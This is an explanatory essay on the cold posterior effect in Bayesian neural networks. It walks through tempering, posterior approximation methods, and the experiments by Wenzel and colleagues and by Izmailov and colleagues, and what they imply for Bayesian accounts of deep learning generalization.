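# What the cold posterior effect says about Bayesian explanations of deep learning generalization

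## Bayesian neural networks, temperature and what a Bayesian explanation claims

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. It makes a prediction by averaging the outputs of many weight settings, and settings that fit the training data better count for more, by an amount that probability theory determines. In practice, researchers often get better predictions when they exaggerate these differences, so that the best settings dominate the average more than the theory prescribes. Researchers call this the cold posterior effect because the exaggeration corresponds to a low temperature in a formula from statistical physics.

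The effect is a practical nuisance for people who build Bayesian neural networks. It also matters for explaining why ordinary neural networks work so well, because one family of explanations uses the same probability theory.

### The puzzle about generalization

A neural network computes its output through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which measures error on labelled examples. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly uses a small random batch of examples to estimate which direction lowers the loss, then takes a small step that way. The goal is generalization, meaning low error on examples outside the training set.

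The classical worry was that a model flexible enough to fit anything would generalize badly. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image classifier with about 1.65 million weights on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and then trained it again with every training label replaced by a random one. It reached 100% training accuracy both times. On new pictures, it scored 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, about chance for ten classes, after training on the random ones. The network and optimizer settings were the same in both runs, so a limit on what the network can fit does not explain why it generalized well after training on the true labels.

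Many weight settings must fit the true labels perfectly and still do badly on new pictures, and SGD somehow avoids them. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favor one function over others that fit equally well, and Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023) note in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* that no learner can generalize from finite data without one. A popular proposal is that neural networks are biased toward simple functions. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that, although classical theory has theorems connecting the simplicity of a whole class of functions to good generalization, they know of none that does the same for the simplicity of an individual function.

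Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, is more optimistic, and points to a bound that has been around for decades. Give each candidate function $h$ a weight $P(h)$ before seeing the data. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the $n$ training examples,

$$\text{true error}(h) \le \text{training error}(h) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}},$$

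where $\Delta$ is the range of the error measure. The bound holds for any choice of $P$, but it is only informative if the function that training finds had a fairly large $P(h)$ to begin with. So it moves the puzzle more than it removes it. Why does training on real data turn up functions that both fit and had high prior weight? That is already a question in Bayesian terms.

### Prior, likelihood, posterior, average

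Write $\theta$ for the full list of weights and $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data, $n$ inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. The prior $p(\theta)$ is a probability distribution over the weights that the modeller chooses before seeing data, most often an independent Gaussian with mean zero for every weight. The likelihood is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ assigns to the observed labels:

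$$p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta) = p(y_1\mid x_1,\theta)\times p(y_2\mid x_2,\theta)\times\cdots\times p(y_n\mid x_n,\theta).$$

For a standard classifier each factor is just the probability that the network outputs for the observed label. Its negative logarithm is the cross-entropy loss of ordinary training, as Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*. Bayes' rule multiplies prior and likelihood to get the posterior, and the Bayesian model average uses the posterior to weight the predictions:

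$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta), \qquad p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D}) = \int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\,d\theta.$$

A prior over weights means little by itself. Drawing weights from it and putting them into an architecture gives a random function, so the weight prior and the architecture together imply a prior over functions. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that this implied prior controls generalization.

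Suppose, for example, that there are only three candidate functions, A, B and C, each of which takes a photo and outputs a probability that it shows a cat. Their prior probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For a training set of two labelled photos, A gives the observed labels probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6, for a likelihood of 0.36; B gives them 0.9 and 0.8, for 0.72; and C gives them 0.5 and 0.2, for 0.10. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.18, 0.216 and 0.02, and dividing these by their sum gives posterior probabilities of about 0.43, 0.52 and 0.05.

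For a third photo, A puts the probability of a cat at 0.9, B at 0.3 and C at 0.5. The Bayesian model average is $0.43\times0.9 + 0.52\times0.3 + 0.05\times0.5 \approx 0.57$, so "cat" is slightly more likely than not. Using only the most probable function, B, would give 0.3.

### Temperature

Temperature, $T$, is a positive number that sharpens the posterior (when $T$ is below 1) or flattens it (when $T$ is above 1). There are two ways to apply it. Full tempering raises prior and likelihood together to the power $1/T$, while likelihood tempering leaves the prior alone:

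$$p_{\text{full}}(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}) \propto \big[p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\big]^{1/T}, \qquad p_{\text{lik}}(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)^{1/T}\,p(\theta).$$

Full tempering and likelihood tempering both reduce to Bayes' rule at $T=1$. The literature names them inconsistently. Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, reserves "cold" for full tempering and "tempered" for the likelihood version, whereas Wilson and Izmailov also use "cold" for the likelihood version. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, define the cold posterior effect as the observation that predictions on held-out data are best at some $T$ below 1.

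At $T = 1/10$ the likelihood becomes $\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)^{10}$. That is exactly the likelihood of a dataset with ten copies of every example, so each data point counts ten times. Here is what this does to the three cat functions:

| | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior at T = 1 | Full tempering, T = 1/10 | Likelihood tempering, T = 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.002 |
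| B | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.998 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Average prediction of "cat" | | | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

Cooling changes the answer from "cat" to "not cat". The two kinds of tempering also give A noticeably different probabilities. A has a higher prior probability than B, and full tempering raises the ratio of their priors to the tenth power, along with the ratio of their likelihoods.

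As $T$ approaches 0, full tempering concentrates all the probability on the weights with the highest posterior density, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Likelihood tempering concentrates it on the weights that fit the training labels best, and the prior matters only among weights that fit equally well. A real network's posterior has many separate peaks, and a sampler that starts from several places will end up on several of them. The cold limit then resembles a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of a handful of independently trained networks. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) explains this connection.

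With a Gaussian prior, each kind of tempering can be written as the other by changing the prior variance. The log prior is $-\sum_j \theta_j^2/(2\sigma^2)$ plus a constant. Full tempering multiplies it by $1/T$, giving $-\sum_j \theta_j^2/(2T\sigma^2)$, which is the log of a Gaussian with variance $T\sigma^2$, again up to a constant. So full tempering with prior variance $\sigma^2$ is equivalent to likelihood tempering at the same temperature with prior variance $T\sigma^2$. For example, full tempering at $T = 1/10$ with a prior variance of 1 is equivalent to likelihood tempering at $T = 1/10$ with a prior variance of 0.1. A full-tempering experiment therefore changes both the weight of the data and the width of the prior.

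The effect of cooling is clear in linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior. Full tempering multiplies the posterior covariance by $T$ but leaves the posterior mean, and therefore the central prediction, unchanged. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, a 2026 paper, contains the derivation. The tempered posterior is the exact Bayes posterior of a model with noise variance and prior variance both scaled by $T$, so cooling amounts to assuming cleaner data. In a neural network, the output is not linear in the weights, so shrinking the spread of the posterior can change the central prediction too.

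### How researchers approximate the posterior

Nobody can compute the integral in the model average exactly for a real network, so all the experiments rely on approximations, which fail in different ways.

Stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo (SG-MCMC) collects samples from a guided random walk. Define the energy $U(\theta) = -\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta) - \log p(\theta)$, which is low where the posterior is high. In its simplest form each step is

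$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \epsilon\,\nabla\tilde U(\theta) + \sqrt{2\epsilon T}\,\eta,$$

where $\nabla\tilde U$ is the energy gradient estimated from a batch of data, $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise. With tiny steps and a long enough run, the walk visits each $\theta$ in proportion to $\exp(-U(\theta)/T)$, which is the fully tempered posterior. At $T=0$ the noise term vanishes and plain SGD remains (the more common version with momentum becomes SGD with momentum). The method is cheap, but the batches add noise of their own and the steps are never infinitely small.

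Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the compute-intensive alternative. It treats $\theta$ as the position of a ball on the energy surface, gives the ball a random push, follows its motion for many small steps that each require a gradient over the full dataset, and then accepts or rejects the end point. The accept-or-reject step, called a Metropolis–Hastings correction, cancels the error from finite step size. Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* that the acceptance ratio is hard to estimate from batches, so SG-MCMC normally omits the correction.

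Variational inference replaces sampling with optimization. It picks a simple family of distributions $q(\theta)$ and looks for the member that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. At $\lambda = 1$ the best $q$ is the family member closest to the Bayes posterior in that measure. Many practitioners set $\lambda$ below 1 because it works better. Dividing the whole expression by $\lambda$ shows what they are doing: the log likelihood picks up a factor $1/\lambda$, so this is likelihood tempering with $T=\lambda$. The mean-field version makes every weight independent of the others under $q$, and so misses any correlation between weights.

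SGD with weight decay finds a single setting of the weights. Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the loss. If the penalty is $\sum_j\theta_j^2/(2n\sigma^2)$, then the total loss is the negative log posterior under a Gaussian prior divided by $n$, up to a constant, and its minimum is the MAP estimate. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) interprets SGD this way when using it as a baseline. Full tempering multiplies the log posterior by $1/T$, which changes the sharpness of its peaks but not their locations. Lowering the temperature therefore gradually turns the Bayesian average into something close to an ordinary trained network.

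### Three different claims

"Deep learning works because it is approximately Bayesian" can mean at least three things, and people often slide from one to another.

(a) The Bayes posterior predicts well. Averaging predictions over it at $T=1$ should match or beat other uses of the same network on held-out data. This is the claim that the cold posterior effect directly challenges.

(b) Ordinary training selects functions roughly as sampling from a posterior would. If so, training one architecture many times from different random starting weights should produce each function about as often as its posterior probability implies. This claim doesn't involve averaging predictions over functions, and it could be true even if the posterior predicts poorly. Studies of SGD as a sampler try to test it.

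(c) Bayesian quantities can forecast what an untested network will do. The best known is the marginal likelihood, $p(\mathcal{D}) = \int p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta$, the probability of generating the training labels from random draws of the prior. Wilson and Izmailov estimated it for CIFAR-10 with growing shares of random labels and found that it fell as the labels got noisier. They also reproduced the random-label puzzle with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that puts a prior directly on functions. It fit random labels with 100% training accuracy and scored 10.4% on the test set, against 54.3% when trained on the true labels. They conclude that the prior allows for noise but gives it little probability, so a network can memorize random labels and still have a strong bias toward structure. This explains a known result well, but a forecast would require computing the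 marginal likelihood before anyone has seen how the network behaves.

There is a firm link between the claim about prediction and the claim about training. Because the logarithm is concave,

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[p(y\mid x,\theta)\big] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\log p(y\mid x,\theta)\big],$$

so on the log score (the log of the probability given to the label that actually occurs) a model average does at least as well as its members do on average. Suppose single SGD networks beat the $T=1$ average on this score, as Wenzel and colleagues reported. Then, provided the researchers computed the average accurately, those networks are not typical draws from the $T=1$ posterior. They could still be draws from a colder one.

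### When T = 1 should be best

The claim that the Bayes posterior predicts well has a theorem behind it. Suppose nature draws the true weights $\theta^*$ from the prior and then generates the labels from the likelihood. Once the data are in, the probability that $\theta^*$ has any given value is the posterior probability of that value; this is all that Bayes' rule computes. The next label therefore really does follow the distribution $p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D})$. Any other forecast $q$ loses, on expected log score,

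$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[\log p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D}) - \log q(y)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \ge 0.$$

An average over a tempered posterior is one of these other forecasts, so it cannot do better on average than the forecast from the untempered posterior. Bolik and Hofmann (2024), in *Optimality of Right-Invariant Priors*, state the result as an average over both the prior and the data, so a different temperature may still do better for a particular $\theta^*$.

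Simulations agree with the theorem. Aitchison generated toy data from a known Gaussian process and found $T=1$ best for both regression and classification. Wenzel and colleagues drew synthetic data from the prior of a small neural network, and both HMC and SG-MCMC predicted best at $T=1$.

With real data, the true function is not drawn from the modeller's prior, so the guarantee no longer holds. The problem is more serious when no setting of the weights matches the process that produced the data. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) explains that, as data accumulate, the posterior generally concentrates on the single setting that fits best, even if a mixture of several settings would predict better. Suppose a model allows only one bell curve of width 1, but the data form two such clumps, at −2 and +2. The posterior settles on a single curve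 centered at 0, where there is hardly any data, although an even mixture of curves at −2 and +2 would match the distribution exactly. Sometimes Bayesian inference does not settle even on the best single setting, and *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) studies such cases.

Aitchison calls the need for cold posteriors "extremely concerning". Wilson and Izmailov think it would be surprising if $T=1$ were the best setting, because every realistic model is wrong somewhere. They seem right that an optimum at exactly 1 would be a coincidence, but a model being wrong does not by itself determine whether the best temperature is above or below 1. Cooling would do harm in the two-clump example, because the posterior is already too concentrated, and Wilson and Izmailov themselves note that theoretical results are easier to get for temperatures above 1. An explanation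 therefore has to account for why the best temperature for neural networks is so often below 1, and sometimes far below it. The theorem assumes a correct prior, a correct likelihood and an accurate computation of the posterior, so the explanation must involve a failure of at least one of the three.

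## The original finding and the case against the standard posterior

Wenzel and colleagues looked for that failure in the same three places: the computation, the likelihood and the prior. They argue that averages at T = 1 predict badly on real tasks, and that the distribution they averaged over at T = 1 was the Bayes posterior and not a poor approximation of it. The second claim is much harder to establish, and many of their experiments address it.

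### Two networks and two tasks

The image task was CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures. The network was a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier with shortcut connections between layers. As in ordinary training, the researchers augmented the data by flipping each picture left to right at random and shifting it by up to four pixels each time it was used. The text task was to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. For this they used a CNN-LSTM, which combines a layer that detects short word patterns with a layer that processes the text in order, and they did not use augmentation. Both tasks used full tempering and an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1 on every weight.

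They sampled with a version of SG-MCMC that has momentum and a cyclical step size. On CIFAR-10, each cycle lasted 50 epochs (passes through the training data). The step size started high, so that the sampler explored widely, then fell to zero along a cosine curve, so that sampling was accurate by the end. They saved one network per cycle and discarded the first 150 of 1,500 epochs, which left 27 networks to average. They also used preconditioning, which rescales each layer's dynamics according to the size of its gradients.

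At T = 1, the average of these 27 networks, taken as Bayes' rule prescribes, classified 88.2% of the test images correctly. A single network trained with SGD scored 92.22%, about four percentage points higher, after a much shorter run.

Accuracy and cross-entropy both improved clearly once the posterior was cooled below T = 1/10, and the improvement held down to T = 0.0001, where the average beat the single SGD network. At that temperature, each image counts as if it appeared 10,000 times in the training data. Wenzel and colleagues plotted the cold results without printing the values, but a later rerun of their code in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) gives a rough idea of the size of the effect, with accuracy of 87.46% at T = 1 and 91.12% at T = 0.1.

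On IMDB, the average scored 81.95% at T = 1, and the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. On both tasks, cooling also improved the Brier score and the calibration error, which measure how reliable the predicted probabilities are.

The comparison with SGD is less controlled than the comparison between temperatures. On CIFAR-10, the SGD network used a weight decay coefficient of 0.002. If that coefficient multiplies the sum of squared weights directly, it corresponds to a Gaussian prior with variance $1/(2 \times 50{,}000 \times 0.002) = 0.005$, whereas the Bayesian average used a prior variance of 1. On IMDB the priors matched, but SGD overfitted after about ten epochs, so the researchers reported its best test result from any epoch, which gives SGD an advantage it would not have in practice. Neither problem affects the finding that the same sampler, with the same prior, did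 better at cold temperatures.

### Earlier papers with cold posteriors

Temperatures below 1 were already common in the literature, and Wenzel and colleagues collected examples. Among papers using SG-MCMC, Li and colleagues (2016) used $T = 1/\sqrt{n}$ because of an implementation mistake. *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020), the source of the cosine schedule, also used a low temperature inadvertently, $T = 1/\sqrt{50{,}000}$ or about 0.0045, and a revision added a study of tempering. Heek and Kalchbrenner (2020) effectively used T = 1/5 by counting each example five times, with data augmentation as an approximate justification. Leimkuhler and colleagues (2019) used temperatures below 0.001.

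Earlier work on variational inference had made similar changes. Osawa and colleagues (2019) reduced the weight on the KL term to 1/5 or 1/10, and Ashukha and colleagues (2020) used weights between 0.00001 and 0.001. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published work in which Bayesian deep learning performed well at T = 1.

The accidental cases seem the most telling, since nobody meant to cool the posterior, and a mistake that ruined the predictions would probably have been noticed sooner. But we can't tell from the list which cause is right. Osawa and colleagues, like Heek and Kalchbrenner, arrived at their factor through data augmentation, which is one of the rival explanations.

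### Did the sampler reach the posterior?

If the sampler was inaccurate at T = 1, we could learn nothing about Bayes' rule from the poor predictions there. Wenzel and colleagues tested four ways the sampler could have been inaccurate.

The researchers also tested whether the sampler's simulation was inaccurate. The sampler simulates a physical system at temperature T, so its kinetic temperature, the average squared momentum corrected for mass, should equal T up to random variation of a known size. The researchers computed the kinetic temperature for each block of weights and counted how many blocks fell within the range that a correct simulation would produce 99% of the time.

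The other check, the configurational temperature, uses the weights themselves. For a single weight with energy $U(\theta)$, integration by parts gives

$$\int \theta\,U'(\theta)\,e^{-U(\theta)/T}\,d\theta = T\int e^{-U(\theta)/T}\,d\theta,$$

so the average of $\theta\,U'(\theta)$ should be T whatever the shape of the energy. With the full method at T = 1, this average came out at 0.94 for the ResNet and 0.99 for the CNN-LSTM. The researchers also removed preconditioning and the step-size cycles, separately and together, to see how much each one contributed:

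| Preconditioning | Cycles | ResNet-20: blocks in range | ResNet-20: accuracy | CNN-LSTM: blocks in range | CNN-LSTM: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 88.2% | 95.4% | 81.95% |
| No | Yes | 97.7% | 88.5% | 76.1% | 51.3% |
| Yes | No | 90.5% | 88.0% | 49% | 74.5% |
| No | No | 67.6% | 86.9% | 38.4% | 50.0% |

They concluded that they could rule out poor simulation "with reasonably high confidence". The table supports this well for the ResNet, whose accuracy barely moved even when the simulation was bad, so the small remaining error is unlikely to explain a four-point deficit. From accuracy alone, I would be less sure about the CNN-LSTM, because its accuracy ranged from chance to 82% depending on the quality of the simulation, and even the best version fell short of the ideal 99%.

 

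A walk that explores one basin of the energy surface faithfully and never finds the others would also pass both checks, because the integration by parts works over a single basin as long as the density is negligible at its edges. A commentary on a statistics blog, *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?* (2020), makes the related complaint that a more powerful test would run several chains from different starting points and check whether they end up sampling the same distribution.

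SG-MCMC omits the accept-or-reject step that makes HMC exact, so the researchers compared the two methods on a problem small enough for both. They generated 100 training examples and 10,000 test examples by drawing the weights of a small network from a prior, feeding it random five-dimensional inputs, and sampling one of three labels for each input from its output probabilities. They then fitted networks with one to three layers of ten units each, using all the training data at every step.

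Because the data came from the model itself, any cold posterior effect would have to come from faulty sampling. This holds strictly only when the fitted network has the same depth as the one that generated the labels, since only then is T = 1 guaranteed to be best. Neither sampler showed the effect at any depth, and their predictions were nearly identical, with a KL divergence of around 0.00001 for the one-layer network and 0.001 for the deeper ones. Wenzel and colleagues concluded that the missing correction cannot explain cold posteriors.

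The samplers' curves for the deeper networks are visibly apart, and the blog commentary cites this gap to dispute how closely the samplers agreed. The gap doesn't matter here because it didn't change the best temperature. Scale is a more serious limitation, since agreement on 100 examples without batches is weak evidence about a ResNet trained on 50,000 images.

**Batch noise.** The noise from small batches acts like a higher temperature. If it caused the poor predictions at T = 1, larger batches should have improved them. The researchers repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with batches of 32, 64, 128 and 256 images, and also varied the batch size on IMDB. A temperature below 1 was best every time. On both tasks, the smallest and therefore noisiest batches gave the best cross-entropy, so batch noise alone does not seem to be the cause.

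**Too few samples.** Networks drawn at T = 1 differ more from each other than cold ones do, so an average of 27 may simply be too noisy. The expected cross-entropy of an average over $S$ networks behaves like

$$C(S) = C(\infty) + \frac{a_1}{S} + \frac{a_2}{S^2} + \cdots,$$

and fitting this curve to the measured values gives an estimate of $C(\infty)$, the result of sampling forever. For the ResNet at T = 1 the estimate was 0.341, against 0.358 for the actual average. This was still worse than the cold results, and the same held on IMDB. The extrapolation assumes that a longer run would produce more networks of the kind already found, so it has the same blind spot as the temperature checks.

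These tests make a crude sampling error unlikely on CIFAR-10, but the chains may still have missed important parts of the posterior. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* later examined this with full-scale HMC and disputed the original finding.

### Improper likelihoods

Bayes' rule needs a likelihood with one fixed factor per training example, and common training techniques break this requirement. Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network using statistics of the current batch, so the output for one picture depends on the other pictures in the batch. Dropout switches off random units during training, and augmentation replaces each picture with random variants. Wenzel and colleagues called the resulting likelihoods "dirty".

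They also worked out what such training does instead. Let $z$ stand for the random choice, such as whether to flip a picture. A proper likelihood would average the probability of the label over $z$ and then take the logarithm, whereas training averages the logarithms:

$$\log \mathbb{E}_z\big[p(y\mid x,z,\theta)\big] \ge \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log p(y\mid x,z,\theta)\big].$$

To test whether this matters, they trained the ResNet without augmentation and replaced batch normalization with a method that does not mix information between images. The best accuracy was now 87.8% at T = 0.0193, against 87.1% at T = 1. The cross-entropy was 0.393 at the lower temperature and 0.392 at T = 1, a difference within the error bars.

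They described this result as "slightly inconclusive", which is too favorable to their hypothesis that something other than dirty likelihoods causes the effect, because a gap of about four points had shrunk to less than one and the gap in cross-entropy had vanished. Their main reason for dismissing dirty likelihoods was that the CNN-LSTM, which had a clean likelihood from the start, still performed better at cold temperatures.

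That makes the case depend heavily on IMDB, where the evidence for accurate sampling is weaker. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* reports that the original IMDB code, run with its default settings, got 85.5% at T = 1. The axis of the original IMDB plot runs to about 86%, which leaves little room for cooling to help. The paper also found that turning off augmentation was enough to remove the effect on CIFAR-10. Each of the two original experiments therefore has one weak point, which is the dirty likelihood in the image task and the less convincing sampling in the text task.

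### Evidence against the prior

The sampler and the likelihood did not appear to cause the effect, so Wenzel and colleagues examined the prior. They drew weights for the ResNet from the standard Gaussian prior, ran the CIFAR-10 training images through each resulting network, and looked at the predicted classes. A typical network gave high probability to the same few classes for every image. Different draws favored different classes, so the average over 100 draws was close to uniform.

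They got similar results with He scaling, a standard recipe that gives each layer's weights a variance of 2 divided by the layer's number of inputs. Setting the bias terms (constants added to each unit's input) almost to zero did not help either. The same problem had appeared in the synthetic experiment, where a Gaussian with variance 1 put nearly all the labels in one class, so they had to use He scaling to get a usable dataset.

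This prior is odd for a balanced set of pictures, but the data can quickly correct that particular oddity. For example, a function might give "ship" a probability of 0.9 for every picture and split the rest evenly among the other nine classes. On 100 pictures, ten from each class, its likelihood is lower than that of uniform guessing by a factor of roughly $10^{76}$. After 50,000 pictures, the posterior would give such functions almost no weight. If the prior causes the cold posterior effect, it must do so through the relative weights it gives to functions that fit the data reasonably well, and we can learn little about those weights from random draws from the prior.

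The other experiments test the effect more directly. In one, the researchers varied the prior variance from 0.001 to 10. The best temperature was well below 1 for every value, and at 0.001 the predictions were poor at all temperatures. Using He scaling for the prior lowered overall performance and did not remove the effect. These results rule out rescaling the prior as a simple fix, but they are equally compatible with the prior not being the cause.

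Wenzel and colleagues also varied the size of the training set. The energy contains one likelihood term per example but only one prior term, so a bad prior should do the most damage when data are scarce. As the training set shrank, the Bayesian average at T = 1 deteriorated faster than SGD on IMDB. On CIFAR-10, it degraded gracefully while SGD's cross-entropy got much worse. Wenzel and colleagues thought the results were inconclusive but "somewhat implicate the prior". The CIFAR-10 result looks more like evidence that the prior is not at fault.

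Finally, they trained simple fully connected networks of different sizes on CIFAR-10. Deeper and wider networks had lower optimal temperatures. They had predicted this, reasoning that an unintentionally informative prior should have more influence in a larger network. However, larger networks are also harder to sample from, so the trend does not show that the prior is the cause.

### A lost advantage from initialization

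SGD may also benefit from standard initialization, which could place it near good solutions that a long random walk at T = 1 might wander away from. To test this, the researchers trained a ResNet with SGD until it converged, switched to SG-MCMC for 500 epochs, and then switched back to SGD. The final SGD phase recovered the original accuracy and cross-entropy, so they concluded that sampling had not destroyed the advantage of the initialization. But the same thing would happen if the sampler had stayed near the first solution, so the result leaves open whether the chains explored enough of the posterior.

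### What Wenzel and colleagues concluded

Wenzel and colleagues said they had neither fully explained the effect nor fixed it. They considered SG-MCMC accurate enough for deep networks and blamed the prior at least in part, though they did not rule out other causes. They also rejected Wilson and Izmailov's proposal to reinterpret tempering as a change of likelihood. They found that averaging over a cold posterior beat using a single network, but noted that ensemble methods that need less computation might be more practical.

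More broadly, they challenged years of research on better approximations to the Bayes posterior. If the exact posterior predicts poorly, getting closer to it is not obviously worthwhile. They recommended finding out why cold posteriors work and designing better priors.

Later work has made a single cause seem less likely. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reports that careful data selection, data augmentation and a bad prior can each produce the effect alone. Cheng and colleagues compared several approximations that need little compute, without augmentation, and found that the choice of approximation mattered more than the choice among simple priors.

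## Sampling and approximation errors as the cause

If inaccurate computation causes the effect, the Bayes posterior may predict well, and researchers have not been averaging over it. Cooling would then help by partly undoing the approximation's errors. One way to test this is to compute the posterior far more accurately and check whether predictions at T = 1 are still poor.

### HMC at full scale

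The most ambitious attempt is *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, by Izmailov, Vikram, Hoffman and Wilson. They ran HMC on a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10, using 512 TPU devices (Google's chips for machine learning). They trained on 40,960 of the 50,000 images, exactly 80 per device. A single sample took about 70,000 steps, each requiring a gradient over all 40,960 images. Three chains together used over 60 million epochs of computation, compared with 1,500 for the original SG-MCMC run.

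They also removed batch normalization and data augmentation, the two features that had made the original image likelihood improper. The other methods in their comparison did not use augmentation either. The last column below gives the share of test images on which each method predicted the same class as HMC. The first row compares HMC chains with one another.

| Method | Test accuracy | Same class as HMC |
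|---|---|---|
| HMC, T = 1 | 89.64% | 94.01% |
| Basic SG-MCMC | 89.32% | 91.54% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.49% | 91.52% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.45% | 88.75% |
| Single SGD network | 83.44% | 85.48% |

The Bayesian average at T = 1 beats a single SGD network by six points, whereas Wenzel and colleagues found it four points behind. Most of this reversal comes from SGD's lower accuracy. The SGD network in Wenzel and colleagues' experiment scored 92.22% with augmentation, which is better than HMC without it.

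The SG-MCMC row is evidence against blaming the sampler. SG-MCMC uses much less compute than HMC but came within about a third of a percentage point of its accuracy, so the missing accept-or-reject step and the batch noise did little harm here. Its predictions differ from HMC's on more than 8% of the images, but separate HMC chains also differ from each other on 6%. The effect on CIFAR-10 also disappeared when Izmailov and colleagues turned off augmentation but kept the original sampler. For image classification, then, the HMC study implicates augmentation more than SG-MCMC, and Izmailov and colleagues also conclude that the effect is largely an artifact of augmentation.

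### The disagreement over IMDB

Wenzel and colleagues used no data augmentation in the original IMDB experiment and still found that the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2, so augmentation can't explain that result. When Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on the same CNN-LSTM architecture at a range of temperatures, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood. Cooling improved only the calibration error, and only slightly.

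The two experiments differ in the prior as well as the sampler. Wenzel and colleagues gave every weight a prior variance of 1. The HMC study used 1/40 according to its main text, or 1/50 according to an appendix. A variance of 1/40 means a standard deviation of about 0.16, so typical weights under this prior are about a sixth as large as under a variance of 1.

This matters because full tempering at temperature T also shrinks a prior variance of 1 to T. The temperatures that worked best in the original experiment therefore correspond to prior variances between 0.01 and 0.2, a range that includes the HMC study's 1/40 (0.025). Some of the benefit of cooling may have come from moving the prior close to the one the HMC study started with.

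Duffield and colleagues came close to making the missing comparison. They trained the 2.7-million-weight CNN-LSTM on IMDB with a prior variance of 1/40 and tried several approximations of the posterior over five random seeds. Cooling helped a lot with a Gaussian approximation but had only a very mild effect with SG-MCMC. It made predictions worse when they ran many SG-MCMC chains in parallel and kept the last sample of each.

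They interpret this as support for the view that crude approximations cause the effect. That seems right for the Gaussian methods. For SG-MCMC, though, the result suggests that changing the prior was nearly enough to remove the effect, since the sampler still used batches and little compute.

It is also unclear whether the prior variance causes the effect. Izmailov and colleagues report that their Bayesian averages performed robustly across prior scales. Wenzel and colleagues found the effect on CIFAR-10 at every prior variance they tried, although those runs used data augmentation. The original IMDB result is also uncertain, because its code did much better at T = 1 when rerun. Running HMC on IMDB with a prior variance of 1 would help to separate the effect of the sampler from that of the prior.

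### Did the HMC chains cover the posterior?

All of this assumes that HMC approximates the exact posterior well. The accept-or-reject step guarantees correct sampling only in the long run, and even 60 million epochs may not be long enough. The 2020 commentary *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?* had already predicted that in a model like a ResNet, HMC "would hardly mix", meaning its chains would rarely move between separate regions of high probability.

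Izmailov and colleagues checked for this with a standard diagnostic called $\hat R$ ("R-hat"), which compares several chains:

$$\hat R \approx \frac{\text{variance of the samples from all chains pooled together}}{\text{average variance within a single chain}}.$$

Suppose two chains track one weight, and each fluctuates with variance 1. If both fluctuate around 0, the pooled variance is also 1, so the ratio of pooled to within-chain variance is 1. If one fluctuates around 0 and the other around 4, the pooled variance and the ratio are both 5. A ratio well above 1 means that the chains are sampling from different regions. Some versions of the diagnostic take the square root of this ratio.

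They computed $\hat R$ for the predicted probabilities on test examples and for the weights. For the predictions, about 91% of the values on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB were below 1.1. Most weights also had small $\hat R$ values, but some had very large ones, and the researchers acknowledged that the chains were sampling from different distributions over the weights.

Differences in weights between sampling chains can be harmless. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the network's list of weights but not the function it computes. Two chains that explore copies differing only by such swaps give the same predictions, so visiting one copy is enough for the model average.

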